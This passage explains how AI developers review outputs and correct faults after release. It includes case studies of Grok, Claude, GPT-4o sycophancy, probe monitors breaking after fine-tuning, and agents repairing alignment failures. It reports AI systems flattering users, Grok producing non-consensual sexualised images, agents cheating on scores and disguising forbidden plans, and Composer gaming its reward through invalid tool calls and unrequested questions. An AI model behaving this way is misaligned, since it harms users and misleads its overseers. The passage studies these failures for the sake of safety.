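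Those errors can also cancel out in the total. About 86 of her 286 conversations are harmful and 200 are sound. If she misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 5% of the sound ones, she reports about 77 + 10 = 87 harmful conversations. That is almost the true number, even though she has missed about nine harmful conversations and sent engineers ten sound ones.

Developers often have two people judge the same outputs and measure how often they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. If two reviewers each marked 30% of the outputs as harmful at random, both would say "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both "sound" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). They would agree on 58% without reading anything. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

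κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the reviewers agreed on 74% of responses and would have agreed on 58% by chance, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 74% is about the middle of the range that OpenAI reported for clinicians rating mental health responses. OpenAI's own kappa could be higher or lower, because it depends on how often its clinicians gave each rating.

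Low agreement can come from unclear criteria as well as from carelessness. Two pharmacists may read an answer the same way but disagree about whether a dose 20% above the usual range is dangerous. The developer can settle that by rewriting the criteria, but if one of them misread a decimal point, the answer needs a second look. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong verdict, for example because they trust the same outdated dosing table. With only one reviewer, nobody can tell how much the verdicts depend on that person. Biswas and Lin, who had one person check their labels, say they can't establish whether other people would draw the same distinctions.

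Every extra opinion adds to the workload. At one minute each, the 286 flagged conversations take less than five hours to review. A service with a billion outputs a day and the same error rates would flag 286,000 a day, which would take about 600 people working eight hours each. If each flagged output required a pharmacist to spend ten minutes looking up a dose, the service would need about 6,000 pharmacists, or twice as many if each one got a second opinion. In practice, a developer has to review a sample, raise its thresholds or hurry its reviewers, which takes away the time they need to catch faults.

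Screening also changes what reviewers read. In the medicine example, harmful answers make up 0.01% of all outputs but 30% of those that reach reviewers, an increase of about 3,000 times. A pharmacist therefore sees many dangerous doses. Someone who reviews outputs about suicide or the sexual abuse of children reads distressing material for hours, with few ordinary conversations in between. Social media moderators have sued platform companies over psychological injuries from similar work.

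Employers can blur images until a reviewer asks to see them, rotate people between subjects, shorten shifts and provide counselling. Most of these measures reduce the number of outputs that each person can judge, so per-minute quotas undermine them. Using software to remove the clearest cases would spare reviewers some of the material, but a larger share of their remaining decisions would be difficult.

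### Faults that nobody wrote a test for

Defenders of human review reply that classifiers and model judges check only for faults that someone has specified, while a person can notice others. For example, a pharmacist checking a chatbot's answers for wrong doses can also notice that it has recommended a drug the manufacturer no longer makes.

Some evidence suggests that people catch faults that automated checks miss. The AI-drafted messages in the Dartmouth study often failed to ask patients relevant follow-up questions. A word list can't detect a missing question, so someone who knows what a doctor would ask has to notice it. Once that person has described the fault, a developer can add it to an automated judge's criteria and check every draft for it. In the *Flycatcher* case, three rounds of AI review left 14 invented cases in a brief, and people discovered them by trying to look the cases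 up. Before OpenAI released a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, some of its expert testers had doubts about the model's behaviour that the company's measurements did not reflect.

In each of these examples, the people knew the subject and had time or a strong motive to check. The experiments with planted errors show what can happen without those advantages, and even experienced radiologists accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions they saw. A reviewer with one minute per output and a form that offers only "harmful" or "not harmful" is in an even worse position. She may well notice the discontinued drug, but she can't report it on the form.

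## Correcting a fault after release

Once a pharmacist has confirmed that a dose is wrong, engineers have to find the cause, because the same wrong number can have several causes. The model may have learned an incorrect conversion, or the system prompt may contain an instruction to round. The hospital's dosing table, which the chatbot checks before answering, may contain a typing error, which retraining the model would not fix. A filter may have removed a warning, or a server may be running the model incorrectly.

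### Finding the cause

Engineers first try to reproduce the output, using the logged conversation, model version, settings and documents. One attempt is not enough, because a fault that appears in 30% of answers has a 70% chance of not appearing in a single rerun, but only a 3% chance of not appearing in any of ten. Each rerun should start in a fresh session, and engineers can follow Garcia-Lorite and Merino in counting answers with the same meaning as one answer.

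They can then change one component at a time and compare each answer's share of the runs. Suppose the chatbot gives the right hourly rate in 70% of runs and misplaces the decimal point in 30%. Without the hospital's dosing table the shares are 69% and 31%, and with a calculator they are 98% and 2%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure such differences with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in each answer's share:

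*D* = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …).

The distance between two sets of answers runs from 0, when each answer has the same share in both sets, to 1, when the sets have no answers in common. Removing the table gives a distance of 0.01, which could easily be chance, while adding the calculator gives 0.28. The fault is therefore probably in the model's own arithmetic, not the table. Engineers can check a filter by reading the answer as it was before the filter changed it, and can check a server by sending the same prompt to another server.

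The next step is to find related outputs and see where they cluster. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault that took months to trace. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar with them. A safety researcher had noticed "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers and asked colleagues to count those words too. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch. Nobody considered this alarming until goblins appeared even more often in GPT-5.4's answers.

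This time OpenAI checked which conversations the mentions of goblins came from. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt calling for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in them as in other responses.

The fault came from training, although it was most visible under the Nerdy system prompt. Responses without that prompt also mentioned goblins more often, so engineers took training outputs that answered the same problems and compared those that used creature words with those that didn't. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. As training went on, the words spread at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. Examples the model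 had written then went into later training data, which could reinforce the habit.

### The available corrections

The times in this table are rough, and assume that engineers already know the cause.

| Correction | Time to take effect | Can a deployer make it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature or account | Minutes to hours | Yes, in its own product |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours, plus testing | Yes, for its own prompt |
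| Add a filter or blocked term | Hours for a term, weeks for a new classifier | Yes, around its own product |
| Correct a retrieved source | Hours to days | Yes, if it controls the source |
| Retrain on new examples | Days to months | Only with open weights, or if the developer offers this service |
| Remove learned material | Weeks to months | Only with open weights |
| Roll back | Minutes to days | Its own prompt and software, but the model only if the developer still offers the old version |
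| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | It can stop using the model |

**Restricting a feature or account** is quick because it doesn't require changing the model. It stops the fault only where engineers apply the restriction, and people with legitimate uses for the feature lose it too. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4, but examples of the habit were still in the training data. Suspending an account stops only one person, who may open another account.

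**Editing the system prompt** changes every conversation that uses the prompt. The model may not follow the new instruction, or may follow it where it does harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction meant to make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy, which limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for weeks, found no harm, and released it in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 16 April 2026. After complaints about quality, engineers used a wider set of tests to measure the effect of removing each line from the prompt. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

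**A filter or blocked term** catches a fault whatever its cause, provided that the output passes through the filter in a form it can detect. Filters also withhold some good answers, and the fault remains in the model, so it can reappear in a product without the filter. Choosing which words to block is difficult too. OpenAI's search for other overused creatures turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, and blocking "frog" would have interfered with answers about biology.

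**Correcting a retrieved source** means changing the document and updating the index the chatbot uses to find it. If the hospital corrects its dosing table, every answer that draws on the table can improve, including answers nobody had complained about. But the chatbot may find an old copy elsewhere, or answer without using the table. Changing the table's layout or units can also cause errors in answers that used to be right.

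**Retraining** adjusts the model's weights using examples of good answers, or pairs in which one answer is better. It can correct answers to questions that the examples don't cover, but what the model learns can also spread to answers where it isn't wanted, as the mentions of goblins did. Retraining is also slow. By the time OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data, GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex.

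**Removing learned material** from a model is harder than adding new material, because no single weight holds a withdrawn dosing guideline or a person's address. Engineers can train the model to make the unwanted text unlikely, but a differently worded prompt or further training may bring it back, and the model may lose related knowledge. Training a new model without the material is more reliable, but can take months and cost a great deal.

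**Rolling back** to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, can be among the fastest corrections if that version is ready to run. It also brings back the faults the update had fixed and removes its other improvements. **Withdrawing the model** stops the useful outputs as well as the bad ones, and people who relied on it may turn to something worse.

### Testing a correction before everyone gets it

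Engineers turn a confirmed fault into a regression test by saving the conversation, documents and settings along with a rule for passing, such as "the daily and hourly doses agree and lie in the published range". They then run all their saved tests on every proposed new version of the model, prompt or filter. If a fault used to appear once in 100 answers, they need about 300 consecutive runs without it to be reasonably sure that it has become rarer (the rule of three).

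A repair can reduce one fault and increase another, as the Mayo Clinic team's new prompt did. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 dosing questions a day, including 2,000 about drugs given by continuous drip into a vein. Engineers correct the hourly rates for these drugs by instructing the model to calculate every dose by the hour. But for some tablets, the model now divides the daily dose by 24 and gives the result as a single dose.

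| Type of question | Questions a day | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous drip | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 20 (1%) |
| All others | 98,000 | 490 (0.5%) | 784 (0.8%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 690 | 804 |

The targeted fault now occurs 90% less often, but the chatbot gives 114 more wrong answers a day. A check on 300 of the other questions would probably miss the increase, since it would find an average of 1.5 errors before the change and 2.4 after.

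Live traffic provides a larger sample. Engineers can release the change to 5% of users, a group known as a canary, and compare the answers these users receive with those given to people still using the old version. Comparing both versions over the same period keeps engineers from mistaking a change in what people ask for an effect of the repair. In a little over two days, the 5% would receive about 11,000 answers to the other questions. About 55 of these would be wrong if the error rate had not changed, and about 88 with the new fault.

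The team should decide beforehand what result will make it reverse the change, because people who have worked on a repair for weeks can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. A rule to reverse at 71 wrong answers would reverse a harmless change about 2% of the time and catch this harmful one about 97% of the time. But grading 11,000 answers at a minute each takes 183 hours, so software would have to do most of the grading.

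Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest scoring each outcome by its harm, multiplying the score by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. If a wrong drip rate is ten times as harmful as a wrong tablet dose, the daily harm in the example falls from 2,490 units to 984. The repair would then be worth keeping while engineers worked on the tablet errors.

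### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on his social network, X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI instructed Grok in its published system prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated software that handled material before it reached the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the update brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. One of these instructions, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct.

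Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes in public. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that on 8 July xAI began removing posts and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. xAI also thanked X's users for helping it find problems quickly. It disabled Grok's public account after an update had been live for 16 hours, but people could still talk to Grok privately.

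xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Musk gave a different impression on 12 July. In a post that Maginative quotes, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and that the next foundation model should be much better.

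Both explanations could be true. The old instructions may have brought out a tendency that the model had learned in training. If so, deleting them removed one trigger but left the tendency. Running the same posts through Grok with and without the instructions, and then through another model, would have helped separate the causes. Publishing the prompt let outsiders check its wording, but not the upstream software where xAI had located the fault.

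### Grok's sexualised images

Grok's next major failure came in late December 2025, when people began asking its public account to undress real women and children in photographs. The company had opened Grok's image tools to all users that month, according to a complaint by the state of Virginia described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images of all kinds between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 20,000 that appeared to show children.

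X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of protest. It blamed the people writing the prompts and threatened to suspend their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that governments around the world were objecting by 6 January. The company limited image generation that week and followed with a broader restriction on 14 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, and would block such images wherever they were illegal.

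The next morning the Associated Press tried the tools and found that free users could still edit images through a button on X, the Grok website and the app (PBS, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). Euronews (2026) reports that the European group AI Forensics also found Grok still making sexualised images after the announcement.

Reuters reporters then ran a more systematic test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, and the company did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. ChatGPT,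 Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

The correction worked on the public account, where the reporters saw fewer of the images and where they were easiest to count. But the chatbot, website and app went on producing such pictures, so each had to be tested separately. Anyone who checked only public posts would have judged the repair a success.

Stopping new images also did not remove the old ones. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found explicit images of celebrities on Grok's site months later, and that xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X* described a Canadian review that found 65 sexualised or exploitative images of children from the period before X restricted the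 bot. Virginia and Oregon have since sued. The company says it tightened its protections promptly.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Sometimes the fault is in the computers running a model rather than in the model itself. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and only in late August opened an investigation, which found three faults.

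| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Worse answers | New routing from 4 September, on every platform by 18 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| An error in the software that selects tokens | 26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Rollbacks beginning on 4 September |

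The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

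The token fault came from an earlier repair. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 after finding that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, engineers corrected the rounding problem they believed was responsible, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so a prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

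Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked outputs by hand and released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks did not show the damage, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. Rare faults also barely change an average score. If misrouting halved the success rate on 0.8% of requests, a model that normally scored 80% on a benchmark would still score 79.7%. Yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code during that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

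Anthropic also announced success too early. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's notice of 9 September that it had resolved two faults, the second in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3, which engineers had learned from user reports. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

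Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Seven months later it had to explain another series of complaints. Besides the word limit in Claude Code's prompt, it had released a fault on 26 March 2026. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the fault made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. The faulty code passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic again said that early reports had been hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. It now plans to try risky changes on a limited group for a while before releasing them more widely, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

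### Monitors that stop working after an update

Retraining a model can also break the probes used to monitor it. Probes read the model's activations, and retraining can change what those activations mean. A broken probe still returns scores, so the failure may go unnoticed.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models and retested them unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations or personal information, or to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

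| Type of update | Combinations tested | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples) | 1,440 | 43% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 240 | 54% | 13.75% |

The 2,520 combinations cover different models, probes, updates and layers, with repeated training runs, so they are not independent cases. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished safe from unsafe requests.

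A weakened probe can make a failed repair look successful. In Duan's tests, the typical personal-information probe lost about 14 percentage points of recall at a 5% false positive rate. If a probe that used to catch 80 of every 100 such cases caught only 66 after the update, confirmed cases would fall by about 18% even if the model had not improved.

The information usually remains in the activations in a changed form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculated a conversion from the new activations to the old ones, so that the original probe could use the converted activations. In a separate test of 216 combinations, 111 probes needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. The standard was fairly loose, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost accuracy or rose above 0.70, but the personal-information probes typically returned almost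 to their original accuracy.

Duan recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tuning. A forecast based on the probe and the type of update can show which probes to check first, but it cannot replace the check. Both models had at most seven billion parameters, so the rates may differ in the largest systems. The repair requires activations from both the old and new versions of the model.

### AI agents that correct other models

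Developers have begun to automate the search for repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, invented claims, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could not train the target on answers from a stronger model or on the test questions.

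Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score for each was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the repair covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 53%. This pushed agents towards repairs that worked in different settings. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise.

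According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault, the repaired models did better than the unrepaired ones. A separate check ruled out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

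For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven faults for which people had made proposals. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and some of the agents' lead may be luck because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the agents mainly as a source of methods for people to refine.

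The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Engineers can do the same by accident if they rerun a failed regression test until it passes. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan or built training data to resemble the benchmark. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

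Since reducing one fault can worsen another, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to reduce all ten at once in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any change that significantly worsened any of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

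Like classifiers and model judges, the agents can work only on faults that someone has already specified. A pharmacist could help turn the forty wrong meropenem answers into a benchmark. But the agents would get far fewer attempts at a fault that takes days of work to appear than at one that shows up in a single answer. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

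## User ratings as a training signal

The agents in that experiment trained models to do well on benchmarks that people had designed. Developers can also train a model on its users' reactions, which number in the millions, cost almost nothing and cover the questions people actually ask. This makes well-liked answers more common, including some that are wrong.

### From a reaction to a reward

Ratings usually enter post-training through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training changes the weights so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. No user rates these answers during training, so developers often train another model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react.

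A thumbs up or down gives a past answer a label of 1 or 0, and so does an accepted or rejected code suggestion. The reward model learns to estimate the probability of a 1, much as a screening classifier estimates the probability of harm. For an edit, the label can be the share of the suggested text that the user kept. A side-by-side choice shows only which of two answers the user preferred, so the reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

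probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an output that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

A reward model can predict users' reactions well but still be poor at recognising good answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a message a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores.

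For this reason, developers combine ratings with other signals, most simply as a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

Suppose a man who missed a dose of his medicine asks whether he can take a double dose tonight, which would be unsafe. One answer is that he should not, and the other is that his reasoning makes sense, with a caution at the end. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

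| Signal | Weight | Answer that corrects him | Answer that agrees with him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Total without ratings** | | **0.81** | **0.62** |
| Predicted thumbs up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total with ratings** | | **0.87** | **0.89** |

The accuracy scores haven't changed, but accuracy now has 54% of the total weight instead of 70%, so the agreeable answer wins. It would win at any rating weight above about 0.27.

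Han and colleagues tested the effect of the weight for hearts on real users. They trained three versions of a model, keeping the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and varying the weight for hearts. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding up the scores for each answer as in the example.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
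|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models trained on hearts learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the model answered a greeting with a goodbye. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart to begin with, so the 28% increase added only about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages, while helpfulness fell by 16%.

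### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind most ChatGPT conversations when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter its users. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and put that model through several checks:

- Offline evaluations ran fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
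- Expert testers talked to the model at length to judge how it behaved, which staff called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for invented claims and deception mainly tracked progress.
- In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version, and the company compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users.

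OpenAI's April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The weighted sum shows how tests of single changes can miss such a problem. In the example above, a rating weight of only 0.2 leaves the correct answer ahead, by 0.85 to 0.80. If engineers replace the ratings with a signal that rewards a personal touch, with a weight of 0.1 and scores of 0.2 for the correct answer and 0.8 for the agreeable one, the correct answer still leads, by 0.83 to 0.70. With both signals, the agreeable answer leads by 0.88 to 0.87. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and called its explanation an early assessment.

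The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in its launch process measured sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

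Those signals were weak evidence that the update was sound. Training had just used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to make answers more popular, and the A/B test measured popularity with the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would pass.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout began |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
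| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback began, which took about 24 hours to avoid destabilising the service |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account |

Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days earlier. In it, the company said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

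In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI agrees that launching was "the wrong call". But this is easier to see afterwards, since testers may also have felt that something was off about versions that turned out fine, and the company has not said how often that happened. A test for sycophancy could have turned the testers' vague impression into a number that was harder to dismiss.

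### What OpenAI did afterwards

The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would treat invented claims, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and better measure whether models follow its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

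OpenAI later ran the evaluations. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. Because the model was trained to improve this score, the results from live traffic are more informative. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures still depend on how well OpenAI recognises sycophancy.

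In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance. The system card for GPT-5.1 included these tests and an early measurement of undesired responses during A/B testing. According to OpenAI, the faster version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the previous model on mental health and emotional reliance, and the company released it anyway, so small declines don't automatically prevent a launch. Test scores also can't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because of testers' doubts alone. Its promise to do so is the one most directly relevant to the April decision.

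### Retraining from live use

The GPT-4o update combined months of ratings into one large release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, almost continuously retrains Composer, its model for writing and editing code, on user interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Software collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. Engineers then update the weights, test for regressions and release the new version if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours.

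In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the model's developer reported them itself without margins of error, but they were measured on users' actual work.

Frequent updates keep the feedback relevant, because reactions to an old version may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested a similar idea on chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from earlier versions. Active users engaged 10.6% more with the model trained on the latest prompts.

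Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training software originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits the model made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The rate of edits dropped until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

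Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will object. They conclude that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. Their second example shows why that condition is hard to meet. Composer was getting good scores for asking questions that users had not requested, and monitoring the edit rate exposed the problem.

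Rewards work better when they also account for the trouble an unwanted output causes the user. Suppose an autocomplete tool earns 1 point for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses half a point for one she rejects, and gets nothing for making no suggestion. If *p* is the chance that she accepts, the expected reward is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above one third. The tool therefore learns to withhold suggestions that she is unlikely to accept. Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that training on live use produced an autocomplete model with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer.

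Acceptance can still be the wrong target. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count the characters that programmers accept and then keep. That measure rose by 20% with a new model.

Meta's chat characters have no signal equivalent to users keeping generated code. Of the eight models that Nie and colleagues released after the public launch, seven increased engagement, but version 12 reduced it by 2.9% among active users. Before release, the reward model had scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to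 exploit errors in the reward.

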